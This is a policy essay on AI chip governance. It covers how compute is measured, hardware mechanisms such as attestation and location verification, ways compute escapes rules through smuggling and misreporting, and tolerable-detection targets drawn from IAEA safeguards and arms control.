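# Tolerable undetected compute as the assurance target for AI chip governance

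## Chips, compute and the ways compute escapes a rule

Compute governance uses rules about computing hardware to steer or restrain the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have turned to hardware because it is the AI input they can most easily find and withhold. Anyone can copy data or code, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks in a building with a large power supply. No such rule catches everything, and some rules can still work when a good deal of compute escapes them. Tolerable undetected compute is the largest amount of computing power that can escape a rule without defeating its purpose.

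The amount of undetected compute a rule can tolerate depends on what the rule is for. An export control restrains buyers in a rival country. The exporting government cannot inspect the rival's data centres, so it checks compliance mostly through its own exporters and through customers in third countries. Domestic licensing restrains companies that train large models at home, and a regulator with legal powers over those companies checks compliance. An arms-control agreement restrains the states that sign it. They check each other, directly or through a joint inspectorate, but the inspected state controls the chips, the buildings and the roads that lead to them.

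### Counting compute

An AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of multiplications and additions at once, and these operations make up most of the work of training or running an AI model. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips are the best known, and Google and Amazon design their own. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of these chips by late 2025. Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a chip of this class draws about a kilowatt at full load. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading designs.

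*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes what has become the standard argument for regulating AI through compute. The argument is that large AI projects use enough chips and power to be detectable, chips are physical goods that sellers can withhold from a buyer, a few firms dominate the supply chain, and computing power is easy to quantify. Quantifying it still takes some care, because people use "compute" to mean different things.

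Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of the kind that AI models use. A total in FLOP measures work done, while FLOP per second, usually written FLOP/s, measures speed. The largest known training run as of mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Regulators have used both measures. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). It also required cloud companies to report large clusters, with a threshold of 10^20 operations per second, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A cluster running constantly at that speed would reach 10^26 operations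 in a million seconds, or just under twelve days.

The usual unit for counting chips of different makes together is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. The peak is for "dense" arithmetic, so it excludes any speedup from skipping zeros. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

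Epoch AI itself calls H100e an imperfect proxy because it is based on paper specifications. A chip also needs fast memory and fast links to other chips, and H100e measures neither. Epoch AI introduced an index in November 2026 that includes both. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on that index, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Two stockpiles with the same H100e figure may therefore not be equally useful to their owners, especially for running models rather than training them. Halving the precision of the arithmetic also roughly doubles a chip's speed, so converting a total in FLOP into chip-days requires knowing what precision was used.

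### A stock of chips and an amount of computation

H100e measures a stock. A stock performs no computation until someone runs it, and the amount it then performs depends on how long it runs and how hard:

$$C = N \times r \times u \times t$$

Here $C$ is the total computation in FLOP, $N$ is the stock in H100e, $r$ is the peak speed of one H100 (about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second), $t$ is the running time in seconds, and $u$ is utilisation, the fraction of peak speed the run achieves. Utilisation is always below one because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and machines break down.

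Taking 40% as a round figure for utilisation, the formula gives these running times:

| Chips in use (H100e) | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP | Time to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 years | 20 years |
| 10,000 | 5 months | 2 years |
| 100,000 | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 700,000 | 2 days | 10 days |

The bottom row is about the size of the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, the largest known in mid-2026. With 16-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, all the times in the table would roughly double.

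Someone with a hidden stock of chips can make up for having fewer by running them longer. 10,000 chips running for two years do about as much computation as 100,000 running for ten weeks. The number of hidden chips therefore limits hidden computation only over a specified period. Running fewer chips for longer becomes less useful as the period grows. Chips do not last 20 years, and training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a two-year run will finish far behind the frontier.

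The size of a compute stock depends on when in a chip's life it is counted, so a customs officer and a data-centre inspector could both count correctly and reach different totals. Chips sold by the end of 2025 came to about 20 million H100e (close to the number of physical chips, since weaker and stronger models happened to balance out). Epoch AI puts the number operating at that date nearer 16 million, assuming that a chip takes about a quarter of a year to get from sale into service.

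### Mechanisms in the hardware

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in or attached to a chip that report, prove or restrict where or how someone uses it. Ansari catalogued 20 such mechanisms, some of them administrative, and rated how ready each one is. The mechanisms a treaty would most need were the least mature.

Attestation is a signed statement from a chip that identifies the chip and the software it started up with. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the silicon, the chip signs with that key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The H100 has this feature, and Google already verifies the chips in its data centres remotely, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Researchers are still working on how to use attestation to verify what a whole training run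 did when the chips' owner wants to cheat.

Location verification builds on attestation. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, such a reply rules out mainland China. The researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that the method shows a chip is no further away than it should be, without revealing its exact location.

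Chip location verification is now in commercial use. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. The software combines data from the servers with communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. It covers a little over 100,000 chips so far, perhaps 1% of what Nvidia had shipped by the end of 2025. The Chip Security Act, still under negotiation as part of the annual defence bill, would make some security mechanism compulsory on exported chips within a year of enactment. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic on-site audits would satisfy the bill's definition of a mechanism. The Semiconductor Industry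 Association called the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia staff told him privately that tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Usage metering counts the operations a chip performs so that an outsider can total them for a training run. The H100 has counters that do this, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware. Ansari judges them the weakest option against an owner who intends to cheat. Meters that could withstand such an owner are still at the research stage and have no working prototypes.

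An operating licence is a cryptographic key that expires. Unless the manufacturer or a regulator renews it, the chip stops or slows down; in one design it falls to 1% of its normal performance. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock in a similar way. As far as is publicly known, leading AI chips have no such mechanism. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported Nvidia's statement in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

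Limits on chip-to-chip communication would let chips within a small group exchange data at full speed but slow every link beyond the group, to prevent anyone from assembling a cluster big enough for a frontier training run. One proposal set the cap for those slower links at 1 gigabyte per second. Ansari rates chip-level limits as speculative, and their value is in doubt even if someone builds them, because start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Such models are small by frontier standards, but the methods are improving quickly.

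In early 2024 CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make on-chip mechanisms secure enough to rely on. Ansari, drawing on the same work, adds four years for enough of the new chips to enter service. Almost three years after the CNAS estimate, attestation and a basic form of location verification have been deployed, but the other three mechanisms are not used for governance.

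### Four escape routes

Compute can escape a rule because nobody registered the chip. Most AI chips are unregistered today, since the international registry that Sastry and colleagues proposed does not exist, and some would remain unregistered after one opened. Huawei's Ascend chips, which made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, come from a separate manufacturing chain from the one that serves Nvidia and Google, so a registry run by the United States and its allies would miss them. This gap matters a great deal for a treaty with China, though hardly at all for an American export control, which targets American technology. Consumer graphics cards are another gap. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have bought gaming chips in bulk and wired them together for AI training, against Nvidia's terms of service.

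Diversion is the route with the most evidence. The seller has a record of the chip and its lawful destination, but someone then moves it elsewhere. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced restricted Nvidia chips reaching China through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, calls the diversion "indisputable" and its exact volume unknown. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

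Location checks give only limited help against diversion, because a smuggler can disconnect the chip. The regulator then knows that the chip has stopped reporting, but has to work out whether it is in Shenzhen, in a repair shop or in storage. CSET researchers therefore expect location verification to raise smugglers' costs and produce leads for physical inspections. They think its shortcomings have had too little attention.

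Unregistered chips and diverted chips are both failures of coverage, meaning the share of all relevant compute that is inside the system of tracking, inspection or chip-level control. A chip can also stay inside that system while its owner defeats the feature meant to govern it. This is a failure of tamper resistance, meaning that the feature took too little time, money and skill to beat. For example, an owner might copy the secret key out of a chip and let an ordinary computer in Malaysia answer the landmark server while the real chip works in China. To counter this threat, Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that chips be recognised by their physical quirks instead of by a stored key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. More broadly, CNAS stressed in 2024 that the commercial versions of these security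 features do not typically have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Researchers repeatedly broke Intel's SGX, a protected area inside its ordinary processors, which shows how hard such features are to secure even in conventional computing.

In the remaining route, the chip stays where it should be and its owner misreports what it is doing or for whom. This sometimes requires no tampering. A developer might understate the size of a training run, or split it among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole run. A data centre in a permitted country might rent its chips over the internet to a customer who could not lawfully buy them, and a location check on the chips would not detect this.

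Outside checks on how compute is used are weak so far. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them. Software that tries to recognise AI training from power draw and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy on cooperative users, but nobody has systematically tested it on people who disguise their work.

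Misreporting of a chip's use can be a failure of coverage or of tamper resistance. If the regulator knew about the chip but had only the owner's report of its use, the failure is one of coverage, because the system never measured that use. The remedy is to put meters on more chips. If the chip had a meter and the owner made it undercount, the failure is one of tamper resistance, and the existing meters need to be harder to tamper with.

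## What it means to tolerate undetected compute

Nobody knows how to close all four escape routes completely, so a government that regulates chips has to decide how much escaped compute it can tolerate missing. If more than this amount, $U^*$, escapes, the rule fails to meet its objective. If less escapes, the rule still meets its objective, though the escape may be a crime or a treaty violation.

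### Amount, time and confidence

An assurance target turns $U^*$ into a requirement that engineers and inspectors can work to:

$$\Pr(\text{no detection within } T \mid \text{escaped compute} > U^*) \le \beta$$

If hidden compute exceeds $U^*$, the chance that the authorities haven't discovered it after time $T$ must be at most $\beta$. For example, a treaty might require inspectors to have at least a 90% chance of discovering any hidden stock above 100,000 H100e within three months. Then $U^*$ is 100,000 H100e, $T$ is three months and $\beta$ is 10%.

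The probability in the formula is conditional on somebody having already exceeded $U^*$. The overall chance of an undetected excess is lower, because many parties will never try, but calculating it requires guessing how likely parties are to try. A verifier can estimate the conditional probability without that guess, for instance by having a friendly team hide chips and seeing whether inspectors find them.

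All three numbers are necessary. Suppose the treaty requires a 90% chance of discovering hidden chips within three months but doesn't specify an amount. If inspectors must find every hidden chip, even one in a cupboard counts, and no inspectorate could meet the target. If finding some of them is enough, inspectors could meet it by catching one careless smuggler. Without a time limit, they could meet it by discovering the chips five years after their owner had finished training. Without a confidence level, the target would either require certainty, which no system provides, or allow a system to pass with a 1% chance of success.

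An assurance target differs from three other measures used in compute policy: legal thresholds, detection rates, and security grades. The legal threshold of 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110 determined which developers had to report a model, but the order set no limit on how many unreported models the government could miss before reporting became pointless. A detection rate is the share of violations that the authorities catch. Customs officers who stop 95 of 100 illegal shipments have still failed if the other five carried most of the chips. A security grade describes how hard it is to break into one device. Weak protection may be good enough if inspectors visit every week, and even strong protection achieves little if half the chips in the country don't have it.

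### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors have worked to a target of this kind since the late 1970s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian material to bombs. In 1977 an advisory group gave the agency provisional guidelines for planning inspections, with numbers for the amount of diverted material, the detection time, the detection probability and the probability of a false alarm (Cochran, 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*).

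The amount is the "significant quantity". The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines it as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", allowing for losses in processing. The time is based on how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming that it had already built the workshops and tested everything else. The glossary's 2001 edition gives the agency's timeliness goals, which are the target times for detecting a sudden diversion:

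| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, fresh | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

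These goals applied to states where the agency had not yet concluded that there was no undeclared material. The agency plans its sampling for a "high", "medium" or "low" probability of detection, defined as 90%, 50% and 20%. The actual probability can be lower, because an inspector may pick the right container but not notice that something is missing from it.

The 8 kg figure reflects physics, but also assumptions about the adversary and the cost of inspections. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) notes that people often mistake it for the minimum needed to build a bomb. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kg. If the IAEA also used 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore thinks the agency's chronic shortage of money makes any change politically charged. Cochran argued that the quantities for plutonium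 and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large. His organisation estimated that a highly capable state could get a one-kiloton explosion from 1 kg of plutonium.

Cochran's complaint about time matters more for compute. He calculated that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, so the IAEA's estimate of 7–10 days is reasonable. But a state that starts with metal could finish its bomb parts well within the one-month goal. Even a ten-day goal would leave too little time for the IAEA to report to the UN Security Council, let alone for diplomacy to work. $T$ must therefore leave time for a response. Ifft, in a paper for the Deep Cuts Commission, an arms control group, calls the response to violations probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes and gives North Korea, Iraq and Iran as examples.

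A target can also be too small for the available instruments to check. Cochran considered a pilot plant that extracts plutonium from 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year. That fuel contains about 800 kg of plutonium, and the plant's accounts are typically off by 0.5–1%, or 4–8 kg. The operator could divert up to a significant quantity in a year and pass it off as measurement error. The operator of a commercial plant ten times the size could divert that much in about a month.

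The target covers only material that the inspectors know about. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) notes that the safeguards system largely missed Iraq's extensive secret programme, which came to light in 1991. An inspectorate can meet its target at every declared site and still miss an entire secret programme, and chip governance has the same problem of coverage.

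American arms negotiators used a less numerical standard. Paul Nitze described it in Senate hearings on the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement by the United States and the Soviet Union to give up their intermediate-range missiles. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) quotes him as calling verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit of the violation. This standard includes an amount (a militarily significant violation) and a time (early enough to respond), but no level of confidence. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker repeated it and added that verification should also detect "patterns of marginal violations" that pose no immediate risk.

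Under the INF Treaty, the United States tolerated the discovery that some Soviet missiles had escaped detection. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty but repeatedly broke its rules, for instance by briefly parking missiles outside the sites where it was supposed to destroy them. Hafemeister judged six listed violations to be militarily insignificant. More seriously, the Soviet Union had passed 72 shorter-range missiles, equal to about 4% of the number destroyed, to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without declaring them. The United States learned of these only in 1990, when East Germany announced that it was getting rid of its share. It concluded that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty, but still judged in 1993 that the treaty had strengthened Western security.

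### How chips differ from plutonium

Hidden chips perform more computation the longer they run and can be reused after a training run, whereas eight kilograms of diverted plutonium is still eight kilograms a year later. A significant quantity of chips would therefore have to be defined by both the number of chips and how long they run.

There is also no agreed amount of compute that corresponds to a weapon. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways of verifying them. Four would ban training outright above a set amount of compute: 10^24 FLOP in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. The highest threshold is 1,000 times the lowest, as if nuclear experts disagreed over whether a bomb takes 8 kg of plutonium or 8 tonnes. Physics also keeps the amount of plutonium needed roughly fixed, whereas better algorithms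 keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

Chips are easier to count than plutonium. The IAEA distinguishes between items, such as fuel assemblies, and bulk material, such as powders and liquids. Inspectors can count items, but they have to measure bulk material, some of which gets stuck in pipes, and the resulting errors let Cochran's plant operator hide 8 kg. Chips are items, so an inspector with access to a data centre can in principle count them exactly, though the count wouldn't show what the chips are doing.

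### Zero tolerance

Some people reject the idea of a tolerable amount altogether. During the Cold War, the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* attacked the assumption that Soviet violations were irrelevant if they brought no significant advantage. It argued that the violations had often been militarily significant, citing the SS-25 missile, which the Soviets developed in violation of SALT II.

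The argument is in some ways stronger for compute. Since nobody knows the dangerous quantity, any $U^*$ might turn out to be too high. Small escapes also add up. The IAEA uses the term "protracted diversion" for a state removing a little material at a time until it has a significant quantity. A government that published its tolerance would also be telling smugglers how much they could take before anyone looked hard for them.

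No inspectorate could meet a target of zero undetected compute. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 100 H100e fit in a 12-metre shipping container whose cooling equipment looks like that of an ordinary commercial building. They also think that nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if the owner is actively concealing them. A system with a target of zero would fail immediately, and the target would give inspectors no reason to look for a site with 50,000 chips before one with 50. The demand for zero can also be tactical. According to the preface to Krass's 1985 book on verification, disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all.

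The law can forbid more than inspectors must be able to find. The INF Treaty banned every missile in its class. Cochran notes that any breach of IAEA safeguards also breaches the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet the agency plans its inspections around 8 kg. A chip rule can likewise forbid every escape while its enforcers set $U^*$ well above zero. Inspectors should still follow up small violations because, as Baker adds, a series of them may be part of a larger one.

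### The best assurance a government can afford

Another approach is to start from the budget and get as much certainty as it allows. Harack, Trager and colleagues come close to this view in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They write that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, and that negotiators will have to weigh certainty against time, cost and security risks. They expect fine adjustments to be possible because there are many verification tools and states can use each more or less intensively.

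An advantage of this approach is that a finance ministry knows what an inspector costs, while nobody can say with confidence what $U^*$ is. The IAEA partly works this way, if Moore is right that money is a major obstacle to changing the significant quantity.

The best affordable system may not be good enough, and its cost doesn't show whether it is. Harack and colleagues imagine a foolproof system that covers 80% of a state's hardware, and argue that how much the other 20% should worry its rivals depends on the political reasons for the agreement. For a country with 2 million H100e, roughly China's total at the end of 2025 on Epoch AI's estimates, 20% is 400,000 H100e. That might not matter much to an agreement on sharing safety information. It would defeat an agreement that banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, since the hidden chips could complete such a run in about a week. Cost may well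 determine what gets built, but someone still has to compare the amount of compute the system could miss with $U^*$ and, if it is too high, either spend more or choose a less ambitious agreement.

The Foreign Service Journal (2009) suggested a similar check for arms treaties generally. It accepted that no agreement is 100% verifiable and proposed three tests: whether the United States and its allies could detect cheating despite efforts to hide it, whether the treaty met their needs given the other parties' record, and whether timely remedies could reverse the damage from a violation. A treaty that fails any of these tests is not effectively verifiable, however much its members spend on inspections.

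### Deterrence

Inspectors don't need to catch every cheat if the threat of discovery stops people from cheating. Cryptographers have a precise version of this idea. When they design a protocol for parties who distrust each other, they typically assume either that everyone follows the protocol or that some participants will do anything to break it. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) introduced an intermediate case, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but does not want to get caught. Protocols that only have to deal with covert adversaries can be much more efficient.

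Naci Cankaya applies the idea to AI treaties in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. On Cankaya's account, verification deters a party from cheating if

$$p \times L > G$$

where $p$ is the probability of detection, $L$ is the cost of getting caught and $G$ is the expected gain. Someone who wants to stay covert has to succeed every time, while the verifier only has to succeed once. If inspectors had an independent 10% chance of discovering a hidden site each month, they would have a 92% chance of discovering it within two years. The months may not be independent, though. Cankaya points out that a state could rehearse its evasion in secret on a replica of the verification equipment, and a trick that works in January will probably still work in June.

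The inequality is hard to satisfy when a party expects a decisive gain. A government might believe that a secret AI project would bring lasting military superiority, and value that at ten times any penalty its rivals could impose. No system would then deter it, because $p$ cannot exceed 1. The penalty may also shrink if the project succeeds, because a state with military superiority is hard to punish.

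However, the inequality assumes that the cheat keeps the gain even when caught. Nitze's standard requires detection early enough to deny the benefit. If inspectors achieve that, the cheat gains only by escaping detection, and the condition becomes $pL > (1-p)G$, or $p > G/(G+L)$. This makes a large difference:

| Gain as a multiple of the penalty | Detection probability needed if the cheat keeps the gain | Detection probability needed if discovery cancels the gain |
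|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | None is enough | 67% |
| 10 | None is enough | 91% |
| 100 | None is enough | 99% |

Timely detection can therefore deter even a very ambitious cheat, but it has to be more reliable than nuclear inspectors usually aim for. The IAEA's "high" detection probability of 90% would fall just short when the gain is ten times the penalty. A government that is sure it has found a way around the inspectors will estimate $p$ to be near zero, so the threat of detection will not deter it.

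Deterrence also doesn't remove the need for $U^*$, because the gain from cheating depends on how much compute the cheat can hide. Hardly anyone would risk sanctions to use 50 extra chips. Cankaya's ideal is that evasion should be "either very likely to be caught, or too small to be consequential", and the draft lists what scale would be consequential as an open question. The inequality is most useful for choosing $\beta$ once $U^*$ is known. A larger gain from exceeding $U^*$ requires a smaller chance of a miss.

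### False alarms

A verifier could meet any detection target by accusing everyone every month, so the IAEA's advisers also set a false-alarm probability. The agency's 2001 glossary puts it at 5% or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1% as an example.

The difference between those two figures matters when few parties cheat. Suppose that one party in 20 cheats in a given year, and that inspectors catch 90% of cheaters but wrongly accuse 5% of honest parties. About half of all accusations will then be false. If inspectors wrongly accuse only 1% of honest parties, about 17% of accusations will be false.

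Automated checks need a false-alarm rate far below 1%. Cankaya expects a verification system for AI to screen millions of workloads a day, and a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms for every million. Cheating might cause a check to fail, but so might a software bug or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every failure as a violation, but cheats will claim malfunction if the verifier accepts that excuse. Cankaya proposes testing the system for typical errors in advance and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends by establishing whether the cause was a fault or malice.

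False alarms also weaken deterrence directly, because a party that expects punishment whatever it does has little reason to comply. If an honest party faces punishment with probability $\alpha$, cheating adds only $p-\alpha$ to that probability, so Cankaya's condition becomes $(p-\alpha)L > G$.

Even a correct accusation may be hard to prove to anyone else. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) describes this as a drawback of Aumann and Lindell's original model, in which the honest party could catch a cheat but had no proof to show others. Later versions of the model added evidence that any third party can check. A treaty member that wants its allies to join in sanctions would need similar evidence.

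A false alarm can last for years, as one did during the Cold War. In 1987 President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of a "likely" violation of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of underground nuclear tests. American agencies had split three to three on the question. Hafemeister, who worked on the issue at the State Department, explains that the government had not properly allowed for geological differences between the Soviet test site and the American one in Nevada. American experts took measurements at the Soviet site in 1988, and President Bush withdrew the charge in 1990.

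### 100,000 hidden chips under three rules

Consider a hidden stock of 100,000 H100e, which is about 0.5% of a world stock of roughly 20 million. Assume that each chip performs 10^15 operations per second at its peak, about right for 16-bit arithmetic, and that the owner achieves 40% utilisation:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{100{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 2.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 29 \text{ days}$$

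Whether a stock of this size is tolerable depends on which rule it has escaped.

The effect of an export control depends on the total number of chips that reach the rival each year, from every source. A hundred smugglers with 1,000 chips each do the same damage as one smuggler with 100,000. If the rival already has about 2 million H100e, those 100,000 chips add 5% to its stock. A single loss of that size would hardly affect a policy meant to slow the rival down, but it would matter more if it happened every year. It is well below most estimates of what smugglers have already brought into China. Late detection is still useful here, because the exporting government can tighten its controls before the next year's shipments.

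Domestic licensing is concerned with the largest single run. If one company has all 100,000 chips in a cluster that the regulator doesn't know about, it can complete an unlicensed run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so the regulator has less than a month to find the cluster if it wants to stop the run. If 100 unconnected companies have 1,000 chips each, none of them can complete such a run in less than about eight years. The same number of undetected chips can therefore defeat the licensing rule or barely weaken it, depending on whether their owners can make the chips work together.

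The relevant measure for an arms-control agreement is the number of hidden chips multiplied by the time they stay hidden. The 100,000 chips perform 10^26 operations in the first month and about 2.5 × 10^27 in two years. Inspectors who can reliably find a hidden site within a month can therefore tolerate a much larger one than inspectors who need two years. The parties would also have to agree on how much computation is dangerous. The hidden chips would reach the strictest limit that Koopmanschap and Barten list, 10^24 FLOP, in about seven hours. They would take more than nine months to reach the loosest, 10^27 FLOP, and the other parties would have that long to find the site and respond.

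## Export controls and the yearly leakage rate

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The controls are meant to leave Chinese AI developers with less compute than they would otherwise have, or at least to make them wait longer or pay more for it. The relevant quantity is the total compute that all smugglers bring in, which accumulates because chips work for years. Export enforcers should therefore watch the leakage rate, the amount of controlled compute that reaches China per year.

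A steady leak builds up a stock until old chips retire as fast as new ones arrive. The stock then settles at

$$S = \lambda \times \ell$$

where $\lambda$ is the leakage rate in H100e per year and $\ell$ is the working life of a chip in years. If chips last five years, a leak of 20,000 H100e a year ends in a stock of 100,000. A government that can tolerate a smuggled stock of $U^*$ can tolerate a leak of only $U^*/\ell$ per year.

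### Three aims

Supporters of the controls want at least three different things from them, and each implies a very different tolerance.

The most ambitious aim is to stop China from training any frontier model, but no limit on smuggling could achieve this, because China has enough other chips to train one. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that Chinese companies had acquired about 1.3 million H100e through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. The Grok 4 run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is roughly what 20,000 H100e perform in a year with 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. A tenth of China's legally imported and domestic stock could complete a run of that size in about eight weeks. If China had only smuggled chips, the controls would have to keep that stock below 20,000 H100e, and so the leak below about 4,000 a year.

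A second aim is to preserve a lead. Suppose that the rest of the world wants to keep $r$ times as much compute as China. If $W$ is the world's total stock and $B$ is what China obtains without smuggling, the room left for smuggled chips is

$$U^* = \frac{W}{r+1} - B$$

With a world stock of 20 million H100e and $B$ at 1.3 million, the formula gives:

| Lead to preserve | Most compute China can have (H100e) | Room for smuggled chips (H100e) |
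|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 3.3 million | 2 million |
| 8 to 1 | 2.2 million | 900,000 |
| 10 to 1 | 1.8 million | 500,000 |
| 15 to 1 | 1.25 million | None |

The tolerance is very sensitive to the ratio. Accepting a lead of 5 to 1 instead of 10 to 1 quadruples the tolerable amount of smuggling. Measuring the lead by American compute alone would lower the tolerance in every row, since not all of the rest of the world's chips are in the United States.

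The third and most modest aim is to raise China's costs. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) argued that even if Chinese labs could smuggle in enough chips for large training runs, enforcement would force them to spend more to keep pace. For this aim, how much smuggling is tolerable depends on the price of smuggled chips. Smuggling defeats the aim only if it becomes so easy that a smuggled chip in Shenzhen costs little more than a legal one in Singapore. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, though one broker's markup was only about 28%.

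The price premium can be converted into a delay. CNAS estimated that chip performance per dollar doubles roughly every two years. A buyer who pays double the normal price therefore gets what the same money bought elsewhere two years earlier, and a buyer who pays 1.5 times the normal price is about 14 months behind. A very rich buyer can avoid the delay by spending more.

### "Tens or hundreds per year"

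The 2023 CNAS paper proposed an explicit limit on smuggling, ideally no more than tens or hundreds of chips a year. As a denial target, this left a wide safety margin, because a single lab working at the frontier at the time needed thousands or even tens of thousands of chips, and China would need enough for several labs to keep up with the United States.

The target was not absurd in October 2023. CNAS's best guess was that smugglers would bring in only hundreds of controlled chips that year, or plausibly a few thousand. But CNAS also forecast that a concerted Chinese effort could obtain thousands to tens of thousands a year, and its simulations ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands.

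CNAS designed a programme of random inspections to give 90% confidence that smugglers had not taken 10,000 or more chips in any six-month period. By the same arithmetic, inspectors would have had about a one-in-nine chance of detecting the smuggling of 500 chips in that time. The programme could have caught a flow large enough to equip a major cluster, but it could not have shown whether the flow was in the hundreds, so CNAS could not have used it to check its own ideal.

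Smuggling soon far exceeded the ceiling. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS later estimated that about 140,000 chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. Even the low end is at least 20 times the ideal limit in the 2023 paper. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, over illegal sales to Chinese customers in a scheme involving 130 B300 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). These servers normally hold eight chips each, so this one scheme involved about 1,000 chips, enough to use up a year's allowance.

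### Estimating the leak

Epoch AI estimated the total with two models, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on the market for smuggled chips inside China. The two estimates should roughly agree, since a smuggled chip normally passes through both stages. Both models are Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with random values for every uncertain input to produce a range of results.

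The diversion model starts from a list of alleged cases in 2024 and 2025 that add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that total.

The larger case, at about 141,000 H100e, involves the American server maker Supermicro. The US Justice Department accuses several employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. In the indictment, prosecutors specifically allege only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. However, they also allege that the front company could not have stored or used what it bought and that most of the servers went to China. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of them reached China.

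The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 chips would be about 111,000 H100e. They may not all have been smuggled, so Epoch AI let the number that reached China vary from zero to 50,000.

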